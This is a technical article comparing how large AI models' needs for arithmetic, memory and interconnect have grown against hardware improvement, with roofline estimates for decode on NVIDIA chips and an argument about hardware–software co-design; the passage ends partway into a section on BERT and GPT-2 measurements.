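# Resource growth of large models against hardware improvement, and the case for co-design

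## What a large model needs and what hardware supplies

A large AI model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers by running the network over large amounts of data. Running the trained model for users is called inference. Both stages need chips that do arithmetic, memory that holds the numbers, and links that carry data between chips. Demand for all three has grown much faster than any single chip has improved. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the arithmetic used in training grew 750-fold every two years between 2018 and 2022, while the peak speed of server chips has grown threefold every two years over the long run.

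Developers who wanted better models built bigger ones, an approach with an empirical basis. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's prediction error falls as a power law in its size, its training data and the computation used to train it, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each further cut of, say, ten percent in the error requires multiplying the resources by the same factor.

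### The arithmetic of training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying that vector by matrices of weights. The forward pass runs from the input to a prediction of the next token. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights, and the cycle repeats.

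The unit of cost is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part; FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Take a layer that multiplies a token's vector *x* by a matrix *W* of *n* weights. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the layer costs 2*n* FLOP. The backward pass needs two products of the same size. One multiplies the incoming error signal by *W*, which gives the signal that the preceding layer needs. The other combines the error signal with *x*, which gives the gradient for *W* itself. Each costs another 2*n*, and the total is 6*n*. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of the Earth's surface, derives the figure in these same steps, so the rule is not peculiar to text. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, training compute is therefore

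*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* equates this total with the speed the hardware actually delivers multiplied by the training time. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 2.7 years to train this fairly small model.

The rule omits attention, the step in which a model compares the tokens of a text with one another. Nearly all large language models are transformers, whose layers include this step. Attention multiplies no weights, and the arithmetic it requires grows with the square of the text's length. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the ratio of attention arithmetic to weight arithmetic as *T*/8*d*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens and *d* is the width of a token's vector. With a width of 8,192, the two are equal at about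 64,000 tokens. The factor of six is therefore a good estimate for training on shorter texts but too low for very long ones.

Strictly, the rule counts active parameters, because some models use only part of the network for each token. The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, makes this adjustment for an older family of models in which each token used half the weights. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models go much further, replacing one large block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A small gating network selects a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 256 experts in each such layer. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the few experts selected, but memory has to hold all of them.

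### What fills the memory

Training a model requires memory for more than its weights. In 32-bit numbers, each weight takes 4 bytes and its gradient another 4. Adam, a widely used optimizer, adds 8 bytes by keeping two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model used as an example in Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*. Smaller number formats and other optimizers change the total, but the weights are still only part of it.

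Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass (such as *x* in the derivation above) that the backward pass uses again. For a network of 64 layers and width 8,192 that processes 4 million tokens at once, storing all of them would take 84 terabytes, according to *How To Scale Your Model*. Engineers therefore keep a fraction and recompute the rest, which saves memory but adds arithmetic. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) uses a whole extra forward pass for this, which raises the arithmetic from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter and token. Gholami and colleagues describe a more selective scheme that cuts the memory up to fivefold for 20% more arithmetic.

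Inference needs memory for the weights and the KV cache, but not for gradients or an optimizer. For every token, each attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which it uses again when processing later tokens. The cache stores these vectors to avoid recomputing them, so it grows with every token. In a 16-billion-parameter example from How To Scale Your Model, the cache takes 512 kB per token at one byte per number. At about 32,000 tokens, the cache for one conversation is as large as the model's weights at the same precision. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache.

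A model answers in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, much as in training, and uses each weight it reads from memory for many tokens. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. It has to read the active weights and the cache again for each token, so the chip does little arithmetic per byte moved. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory. Batching, which handles several users' tokens in one step, eases the memory limit because the chip can use one reading of the weights for all of them.

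### Arithmetic, memory and links

An accelerator is a chip built for this kind of work, most often a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia or a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) from Google. Each accelerator provides three resources in a fixed proportion.

Arithmetic is the one that advertisements quote, as peak FLOP/s. Real jobs achieve only a share of the peak, their utilization.

Memory capacity determines whether a model fits on a chip, and memory bandwidth, the bytes per second that move between memory and processor, determines how fast the arithmetic units get their data. A chip can have plenty of one and too little of the other. Current accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. By Ma and Patterson's figures, one stack of the 2026 generation, HBM4, holds up to 64 GiB and moves 2,048 GB per second. The 7-billion-parameter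 model takes 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so a single stack needs about 7 milliseconds to deliver its weights once, and a decode step takes at least that long regardless of the processor's FLOP/s.

The third supply is interconnect, the links between chips, which are faster within a server or rack than between racks. Before large language models, inference usually ran on one chip. Now the weights alone often exceed one chip's memory, so the model is split across chips that must exchange results at every layer. An MoE adds more traffic because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Bandwidth matters most in training, where messages are large, but Ma and Patterson argue that latency matters more in decode, where messages are small and frequent.

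### Why chips stopped getting faster by themselves

For decades, two trends meant that the same software ran faster on a computer bought two years later. Moore's law, as Gordon Moore stated it in 1975, projected that the density of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard of IBM, held that power per transistor would fall as density rose, so that a square millimetre of silicon would do more work without getting hotter. Neither trend still holds. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) dates the slowing of Moore's law to around 2000 and finds that chips were about 15-fold behind its projection by 2018. Dennard scaling slowed sharply in 2007 and had almost ended by 2012.

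Supply voltage could not keep falling as transistors shrank. Lowering it without losing speed requires lowering the threshold voltage at which a transistor switches on, and if the threshold is too low, current leaks through the transistor even when it is off. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, reported that at supplies of about 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage already took a significant part of total power, so a further cut would raise the power needed for the same performance. They calculated that if engineers keep shrinking transistors and wires by a factor *s* at constant voltage, density rises by *s*², speed rises by *s*, and the power of each circuit stays the same. Heat per unit of area therefore grows by *s*². With the usual factor of √2 per generation, it quadruples in two generations.

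Dennard and his co-authors suggested putting more processors on the chip and running them at a somewhat lower voltage. They projected that two generations of shrinking would allow four times as many processors for the same total power, each about 32% faster. The industry adopted multiple processors, but these help only programs that can be split into parallel parts. For ordinary programs, annual performance gains fell from roughly 50% before 2002 to about 3%.

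Neural networks split into parallel parts, which gave hardware designers another way to speed them up. Google's first TPU, in service since 2015, has a grid of 256 × 256 units that multiply and add 8-bit numbers, and software-controlled memory in place of an ordinary processor's caches. On six inference workloads from Google's data centres, it ran 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor, using less than half the power. Most of that gain came from the different design, and later chips cannot repeat the gain from removing general-purpose machinery.

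### The memory wall

Arithmetic speed had long been pulling away from memory speed. Ousterhout (1990), in *Why Aren't Operating Systems Getting Faster As Fast as Hardware?*, ran a set of benchmarks on ten machines because the fast ones had seemed slower than they should be. A DECstation 3100 executed instructions about 13 times as fast as an older MicroVAX II, but when copying blocks of data too large for its cache from one part of memory to another, it was only about one and a half times as fast. Ousterhout attributed part of the difference to a one-time change in processor design, but he still expected memory to keep falling behind and warned that "some classes of applications may be limited by memory performance".

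The name came five years later. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, started from the cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. If a share *p* of accesses finds its data there, the average access takes

*p* × (cache time) + (1 − *p*) × (main-memory time).

Even a perfect cache misses the first time a program uses any data, so the hit rate *p* stays below one. Wulf and McKee assumed that processors improved by 80% a year and main memory by 7%, and that 1% of accesses missed. The average access would then take 1.52 processor cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. About one instruction in five refers to memory, so once the average access took more than five cycles, a faster processor would not make programs run faster. They added that their prediction was "probably wrong too", like earlier forecasts of an end to progress.

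The memory wall forecast was wrong as a claim about all programs, and Anton Ertl explains why in *The Memory Wall Fallacy*. The number of first-time cache misses depends on how much memory a program touches and hardly at all on how many instructions it executes, so it makes no sense to assume a fixed miss rate. A long computation on a modest amount of data spends little time waiting for memory. Ertl accepts that the gap between processor and memory speed is widening, and that programs that rarely reuse data suffer from it.

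Decode reads gigabytes of weights at each step and doesn't return to the first of them until the next step, by which time an ordinary cache has overwritten them. Two chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid this problem by filling very large chips with fast memory and using no external memory. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon became too large for the on-chip memory, and both companies had to add external memory. Gholami and colleagues now use "memory wall" more broadly to cover capacity, bandwidth and delay, both within chips and between them.

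### What co-design means

Designers of each layer of a computer system normally take the other layers as given. IBM set this pattern in 1964 with the System/360, a family of computers that shared one instruction set, the commands through which software controls hardware, although their speeds differed by a factor of up to about 50. Programmers could ignore the circuits, which engineers could change without breaking the programs.

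Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, complain that "AI algorithms assume static backends" while chip designers build for models that soon become obsolete. Models change within months and hardware takes years, so chip designers have to guess what future models will need. Sometimes neither side can move first. Fast 4-bit arithmetic on a chip is of little use in training until a training method tolerates 4-bit numbers, and researchers have less reason to develop that method while no chip would run it faster.

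Co-design means choosing the model, training algorithm, software and hardware to suit one another. Fitting a model to an existing chip is weaker than co-design because only the model changes, but it may be enough. Kaplan and colleagues found that, within a wide range, a network's width and depth have minimal effect on its error, so a designer can choose the shape that an existing chip runs best.

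Hennessy and Patterson argue for the stronger form. Because general-purpose processors have nearly stopped improving, they say, large gains will require "a vertically integrated design team" that understands everything from the application down to the silicon. But their history of the field includes a cautionary example, the Itanium processor. Intel and Hewlett-Packard designed it on the assumption that compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions, would find work for many parallel units at once. Compilers good enough to do so never arrived, and the chip failed in the market. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work for chip makers, set a target of making AI a thousand times more efficient within ten years through co-design.

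For each resource, the size of the gap between what models need and what hardware supplies is therefore a separate question from whether closing it requires co-design. More chips and improvements within single layers of the stack might be enough.

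## Comparing the growth of demand with the growth of hardware

A fair comparison of demand and hardware uses the same resource, matching units and the same years for both. Growth in training compute, in FLOP, can be compared with growth in hardware speed, in FLOP/s, if training runs don't get longer. Growth in the size of a model's weights, in bytes, can be compared with growth in a chip's memory capacity.

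Researchers then fit an exponential to each side. They plot the logarithm of the quantity against the date and draw the best straight line through the points; its slope gives the growth rate. A fitted line is safer than dividing the last value by the first, because one odd model at either end can change that ratio a great deal. Published rates also use different intervals, and converting them takes a power. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* in *T* years grows each year by a factor of

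*g*^(1/*T*)

and doubles every *T* × ln 2 / ln *g* years. Growth of five times a year is thus 25 times in two years, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

"Hardware supply" can mean the speed of one chip, the speed that a dollar buys, or the combined speed of all the chips in the world. Speed per chip determines how many chips a job needs, and speed per dollar determines what the job costs. Only the world total bears on whether enough chips exist. A developer may need ten times as many chips as two years ago and have no trouble buying them, so anyone describing a gap between demand and supply has to specify which measure of supply they are using.

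### The rates for 2018 to 2022

Alongside the 750-fold growth in training compute, Gholami and colleagues reported that the number of parameters in large transformers grew 410-fold every two years between 2018 and 2022, while the memory of a single accelerator doubled. They also reported that, over 20 years, peak FLOP/s grew threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Compounded over the 20 years, these rates amount to growth of about 60,000-fold in peak FLOP/s, 100-fold in memory bandwidth and 30-fold in interconnect bandwidth.

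All of these rates come from linear regressions. Gholami and colleagues left recommendation systems out of the parameter trend. They also left reinforcement learning out of the compute trend, because most of its computation goes to simulating an environment. They counted the FLOP each model required, so differences in chip utilization between laboratories do not affect the result.

Demand grew 750-fold every two years and hardware 3.0-fold, so the gap between them widened 250-fold every two years. The demand figure covers four years and the hardware figure 20, but this difference matters little because recent hardware growth is close to the long-run rates. From NVIDIA's V100 of 2017 to its H100 of 2022, 16-bit arithmetic speed rose about 2.3-fold every two years and memory bandwidth about 1.7-fold. A bigger problem is that the 20-year line starts with a computer using an R10000, a general-purpose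 processor of the 1990s, and therefore includes the one-time gain from the switch to accelerators.

The growth rate for demand is less likely to last than the rate for hardware. At 750-fold every two years, training compute would grow by a factor of more than half a million in four years. Gholami and colleagues wrote that growth at the 410-fold rate would not be feasible for long, even for the largest companies.

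### The rates in November 2026

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps public databases of AI models and chips. Its *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Training cost grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023.

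These three rates allow a simple check. The compute that a developer buys equals the money spent multiplied by the compute per dollar, so the growth rates should multiply too:

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2.

The result is close to 5, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The compute trend starts in 2020 and the price trend in 2023, and the cost figure is given without a period or a method. The two trends also count operations differently. For its price trend, Epoch AI took 24 kinds of chip sold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, added up their peak performance in each quarter, and divided the total by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars. It defined performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits therefore shows no gain, whereas the training-compute trend counts 8-bit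 and 16-bit operations equally.

Cost is growing 3.5 times a year, and multiplying that by the annual growth in price-performance gives a figure between 4 and 6 if price-performance grows by a factor of 1.14 to 1.71. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Multiplying 3.5 by those two rates gives 3.7 and 7, which fall on either side of the 4 to 6 range.

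The check suggests that cheaper computing accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth in training compute and higher spending for most of the rest, because a factor of 1.49 is about a quarter of a factor of 5 on a logarithmic scale. This is consistent with separate evidence in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* that the largest driver since 2018 has probably been the number of chips in training clusters, though longer training runs and better hardware have also contributed.

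An industry average may also be a poor guide to one developer's costs. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offered about two and a half times as much peak performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300 at the end of 2025. Part of that difference arises because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and NVIDIA's at what customers pay, which includes NVIDIA's profit.

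Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 led a surge in purchases. Because the compute used in the largest training runs grows faster, by a factor of 5 a year, those runs must either last longer or take up a growing share of new chips, and neither can continue indefinitely.

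The chips shipped since 2022 can together move 70 million terabytes per second to and from their HBM, and Epoch AI puts the growth of that total at 4.1 times a year. Comparing this rate with the 2.5 for arithmetic doesn't show that memory bandwidth is growing faster, because the 4.1 describes everything shipped since 2022 and the 2.5 describes the sales of a single quarter. A running total that starts near zero grows fast at first whatever happens to sales. If chip makers had shipped the same bandwidth every quarter from the beginning of 2022, the total would still have doubled during 2023. The two kinds of measure can differ even within one year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while new installations grew 2.7-fold.

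Some inputs to the bandwidth total are also uncertain. NVIDIA reports H100 and H200 sales together although the two chips have different memory, so Epoch AI had to estimate the mix from press reports and company statements. The growth rate stays between 4.0 and 4.5 under different assumptions about chip variants. The estimate counts shipped chips, some of which are not yet running.

The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of period. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through many steps on its own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The inference figure is based on an index that includes memory and links between chips as well as FLOP/s, so it reflects growth that a measure of arithmetic alone would miss.

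The following table converts the rates to common intervals. The rates for 2018–2022 and for 20 years come from Gholami and colleagues, and the others come from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per two years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, per model | 2018–2022 | 750 | 27 |
| Parameters, per model | 2018–2022 | 410 | 20 |
| Memory capacity, per chip | 2018–2022 | 2 | 1.4 |
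| Peak FLOP/s, per chip | 20 years | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth, per chip | 20 years | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Interconnect bandwidth, per chip | 20 years | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Training compute, per frontier language model | since 2020 | 25 | 5 |
| Training cost, per model | no period given | 12 | 3.5 |
| Chip performance, per dollar | 2023–2025 | 2.2 | 1.49 |
| Computing power sold per quarter, world | since 2024 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
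| HBM bandwidth shipped, running world total | since 2022 | 17 | 4.1 |

On the newer figures, demand grows 25-fold every two years while performance per dollar grows 2.2-fold. The gap therefore still widens about 11-fold in that time, and developers cover it by spending more. Anyone who plans on the older figure of 250-fold will overestimate the gap by a factor of more than 20 after two years and about 500 after four.

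### Chip generations from the V100 to Rubin

Specification sheets show supply per chip more directly. The next table gives dense 16-bit speeds, which apply to ordinary matrices. Manufacturers also publish "sparse" speeds, usually twice as high, for matrices in which a fixed share of the entries is zero. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs in the same server or rack.

The V100 figures are from NVIDIA (2019). The H100's speed and link bandwidth are from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), and its memory figures are from *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of chip profiles by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. For the two Blackwell chips, NVIDIA publishes totals for a rack of 72 GPUs. The table shows those totals divided by 72, with the speeds also halved to convert them from sparse to dense. NVIDIA lists the Rubin figures per GPU. The table omits the A100,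 which came between the V100 and the H100.

| GPU | Year | 16-bit TFLOP/s | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth | NVLink bandwidth | FLOP per byte of HBM bandwidth | FLOP per byte of NVLink bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 32 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 0.3 TB/s | 139 | 417 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 296 | 1,100 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 2,500 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 313 | 1,389 |
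| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 2,500 | 278 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 313 | 1,389 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 208 | 1,333 |

Over nine years, 16-bit speed rose 32-fold, memory bandwidth 21-fold, link bandwidth 10-fold and memory capacity 9-fold, equivalent to factors of 2.2, 2.0, 1.7 and 1.6 every two years. Memory bandwidth has kept closer pace with 16-bit arithmetic than the long-run rates of 1.6 for bandwidth and 3.0 for arithmetic would suggest. Since the H100, memory bandwidth has grown faster than 16-bit arithmetic, and the ratio of FLOP to bytes fell by a third from Blackwell to Rubin. Memory capacity and link bandwidth have grown more slowly than memory bandwidth.

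Hardware growth is faster if each chip runs in its fastest number format. Chip designers have devoted much of each new generation's arithmetic to narrower numbers, and a GPU can fit many more 4-bit multipliers than wider ones into the same area.

| GPU | Fastest dense format | Peak speed (10¹⁵ operations/s) | Operations per byte from HBM | Operations per number from HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16-bit | 0.125 | 139 | 278 |
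| H100 | 8-bit | 1.98 | 591 | 591 |
| GB200 | 4-bit | 10 | 1,250 | 625 |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 15 | 1,875 | 938 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35 | 1,823 | 911 |

In these terms, arithmetic has grown 280-fold since the V100, or 3.5-fold every two years, and operations per byte have risen 13-fold. The familiar picture of a memory wall that gets steeper with every generation therefore depends mostly on letting the number format change. But a 4-bit number takes up a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, so operations per number fetched have risen only 3.3-fold. That is the fairer measure for a model whose weights and other data all shrink with the format. For a model that computes in 4 bits but keeps its cache in 8 or 16, the figure lies between 3.3 and 13.

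Even these specifications can change after launch. When Rubin launched, Wccftech, a hardware news site, listed 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink, but NVIDIA now lists 19.2 and 3 TB/s. SemiAnalysis had predicted the memory shortfall because NVIDIA had asked its suppliers for speeds well above the HBM4 standard and they were struggling to reach them. It thought the first shipments would probably be closer to 20 TB/s. A memory bandwidth growth rate calculated from the launch figures is now about 15% too high.

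### Common errors in growth comparisons

The choice of start year distorts the comparison most. When transformers appeared in 2017, language models were small compared with the largest AI systems of other kinds, so developers could scale them very quickly just by catching up. In Epoch AI's data up to May 2024, training compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017. Among the ten largest language models at any given time, growth slowed around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3, and then continued at a factor of about 5 a year (90% interval 3.1 to 7.3). Half of the 2018–2022 window that Gholami and colleagues used falls before that slowdown.

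Extrapolating from GPT-3 shows how much the assumed growth rate matters. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020 and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, and 5 times a year gives 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between the two. Growth of 750-fold every two years gives about 3 × 10²⁷, roughly 150 times the GPT-4 estimate.

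A few unusual systems can also change the estimated growth rate. DeepMind's Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used enormous amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Epoch AI's best estimate of compute growth for frontier models since 2018 is 3.3 times a year with those two systems in the data and 4.2 times a year without them. Epoch AI prefers to leave them out, but acknowledges that the estimate is sensitive to such choices.

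Comparisons of hardware speed are unreliable when they mix number formats. Epoch AI found that accelerators ran on average about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on dedicated matrix units as with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. Such gains from narrower formats equal three to nine years of normal progress. A model that tolerates the narrower format does benefit, but each gain happens only once, and a trend line that runs through several of them will look like steady improvement. With the format fixed at 32 bits, speed doubled every 2.3 years, which is 1.8-fold growth every two years, while memory bandwidth doubled about every four years. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that speed grew at nearly the same pace with the format fixed at 16 bits, 36% a year. These rates are well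 below the 3.0-fold growth every two years that Gholami and colleagues report, and changes of format probably explain part of the difference.

Comparing hardware speeds over time in a fixed number format is useful only if AI models use that format. Ma and Patterson illustrate the widening gap with NVIDIA's 64-bit speed, which rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold. Scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but neural networks rarely do, and NVIDIA has since cut back on 64-bit performance. The GB200 reaches 40 TFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, while the newer GB300, by NVIDIA's rack figures, reaches about 1.4. The GB300 is nearly 30 times slower at 64 bits, yet it is 50% faster at 4 bits. Its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds did not change, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

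The most extreme comparisons change several things at once. Wccftech claimed 40 million times more compute in ten years in the headline of its Rubin article. The table above shows that the compute of one GPU rose 32-fold in nine years in a fixed format, and 280-fold in the fastest format available on each GPU. A factor in the millions has to come from counting many more chips or from changing the unit.

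Mixture-of-experts models can also cause confusion because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so using the total as N in the formula 6ND would overstate its training compute 18-fold. A chart that includes both older models, which use every parameter for every token, and newer mixture-of-experts models will show a jump in size without a matching jump in arithmetic.

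Old rates are also still cited as if they were current. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing, repeats the figures of 60,000-fold growth in compute and 100-fold growth in bandwidth over two decades, and adds that the gap widens with every generation. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, it narrowed from Blackwell to Rubin. Supply rates go out of date too. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it put the improvement in cost-effectiveness at 30% a year, but its figure for recent purchases is 49%. Pairing an old demand rate with an old supply rate exaggerates the gap between demand and supply, because it overstates the growth of demand and understates the improvement in hardware.

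DeepSeek publishes the sizes of its models, which allows a small test of the 410-fold rate. DeepSeek-V2, its flagship of May 2024, has 236 billion parameters. V4, its 2026 flagship, has 1.6 trillion, about 7 times as many. At 410-fold growth every two years, V4 would have had 97 trillion. The factor of 7 is not an estimate for the whole field, because it comes from one laboratory that already had a large model at the start, and most of its American competitors keep their parameter counts secret. But it does show that a leading developer can remain competitive with much slower growth.

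Even 7-fold growth outpaces the growth of memory. Between the GB200 of 2024 and Rubin, HBM capacity per GPU rose about 1.5-fold, from 186 to 288 GB, while HBM became more expensive per gigabyte. At a constant number of bytes per parameter, holding the weights of DeepSeek's 2026 flagship on 2026 GPUs therefore takes more than four times as many chips as holding those of its 2024 flagship on 2024 GPUs.

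## Finding which resource runs out first

A new chip rarely improves its arithmetic, memory and links by the same factor, so it speeds up some jobs more than others. The gain depends mainly on how much arithmetic a job does for each byte it moves. Engineers can estimate the gain from the chip's datasheet and a description of the model.

### The roofline method

Suppose that a job performs *F* FLOP and moves *M* bytes between memory and processor. On a chip with peak speed *P* and memory bandwidth *β*, the arithmetic takes at least *F*/*P* seconds and the data movement at least *M*/*β*. A chip that does both at once needs at least the longer of these two times. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, expressed this limit as a bound on speed:

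attainable FLOP/s = min(*P*, *β* × *I*).

Here *I* = *F*/*M* is the arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP per byte moved. On a graph of speed against intensity, the bound rises in a straight line and then runs flat, like a roof. The two limits meet at the balance point

*I*\* = *P*/*β*.

Bandwidth limits the job below this intensity, and arithmetic limits it above. Some chips and programs cannot completely overlap data movement with arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* notes that the total time is then at most the sum of the two times, which is never more than twice the longer one.

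Williams and his co-authors compared two AMD processors that fitted the same socket. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak speed but the same memory bandwidth, so the balance point moved from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. A program with an intensity of 1 or less gained nothing from the upgrade. They counted only the traffic that reaches main memory, so reusing data in the cache raises a program's intensity.

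For a language model, the important case is multiplying a batch of *B* token vectors by a matrix of *n* weights, which takes 2*nB* FLOP. If the matrix is much larger than the vectors, nearly all the traffic is weights, which take up *qn* bytes at *q* bytes per weight. The intensity is then 2*B*/*q*, which depends on the batch size and the number format but not on the size of the matrix.

### Decode on one H100

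According to NVIDIA's datasheet, the H100 has 80 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s and a dense 8-bit speed of 1,979 TFLOP/s. Dividing the speed by the bandwidth gives a balance point of 591 FLOP per byte.

A dense model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 GB in 8-bit weights and just fits on the chip. For a single user, each new token requires one reading of all the weights:

70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 20.9 ms.

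The arithmetic for that token is 2 × 70 billion FLOP, which takes 0.07 ms at peak speed. Bandwidth therefore limits generation to at most 48 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time.

A second user adds another 0.07 ms of arithmetic but no weight traffic, because the chip applies each weight to both users' tokens. Arithmetic takes as long as weight traffic at a batch of 20.9 ÷ 0.07, or about 295 users. Up to that point, each step still takes 20.9 ms, and the chip's total output rises from 48 to about 14,000 tokens per second. Beyond it, a larger batch lengthens every step without raising total output.

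The same threshold applies to 16-bit weights with 16-bit arithmetic, because the memory traffic doubles and the peak speed halves. Storing the weights in 8 bits but computing in 16 cuts the threshold to about 148 tokens. Using the sparse peak speed by mistake doubles the estimate to about 590. A mixture-of-experts model has a much higher threshold, because the chips must read nearly every expert for a large batch while each token uses only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has about 18 times as many parameters as it uses per token, which puts its threshold near 5,400 tokens.

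The limiting resource depends on how many tokens share one reading of the weights, whether they belong to one text or to many. A prompt of 512 tokens passes the threshold on its own, so arithmetic limits prefill even for a single user. *MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026) describes a Python tool for such estimates and applies it to a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers on two H100s. The tool estimates that prefill takes 72 ms for a 512-token prompt and decode takes 21 ms for each token of the answer, which makes prefill 148 times as fast per token.

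### What the KV cache changes

The threshold of 295 leaves out the KV cache. According to MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing*, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B needs 20 GiB of cache in 16-bit numbers for a prompt of 65,536 tokens. That is 320 KiB per token, or 160 KiB if the cache also uses 8-bit numbers.

On the single H100, memory capacity runs out long before arithmetic. The weights leave 10 GB free, enough for about 61,000 cached tokens. Dividing these among 295 users gives each about 200, too few for most conversations. If each user needs 8,192 tokens, only seven users fit. A step then takes 23.7 ms, and the chip produces about 300 tokens per second instead of 14,000.

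Eight H100s that share one copy of the weights have room for about 420 such conversations. Ignoring the time spent moving data between chips, they would produce roughly 2,200 tokens per second per chip, more than seven times the output of a single chip working alone. Even so, the arithmetic units would be busy less than a fifth of the time.

Bandwidth is still the limit there because each user's cache serves only that user. If one conversation's cache takes up *c* bytes and the weights take up *W*, a decode step has to move *W* + *Bc* bytes. Setting the time for this equal to the time for the arithmetic, 2*NB*/*P*, gives the batch size at balance:

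*B* = *W* / (2*Nβ*/*P* − *c*).

With no cache, the result is 295 again. With 1,000 cached tokens per user, it is more than 900. At roughly 1,500 tokens the denominator reaches zero, because reading one user's cache then takes as long as doing that user's arithmetic, and for longer conversations no batch is large enough to make arithmetic the limit. (The formula omits the arithmetic of attention itself, which changes these figures by less than ten percent.)

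The common advice that a batch of 300 makes decode compute-limited therefore holds only for short contexts or for models with much smaller caches. Large batches also make users wait. *Inference Arithmetic*, a technical essay, explains that providers can sell delayed processing more cheaply because nobody is waiting for the answer, so they can collect requests into much bigger batches.

### The BERT and GPT-2 measurements

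Gholami and colleagues tested the effect of intensity on real hardware by running three older language models on an Intel Gold 6242, a general-purpose server processor. BERT-Base and BERT-Large are encoders, which process all the tokens of a text at once. GPT-2 is a decoder, which generates text one token at a time. The comparison assumed 8-bit numbers and a batch size of 1.

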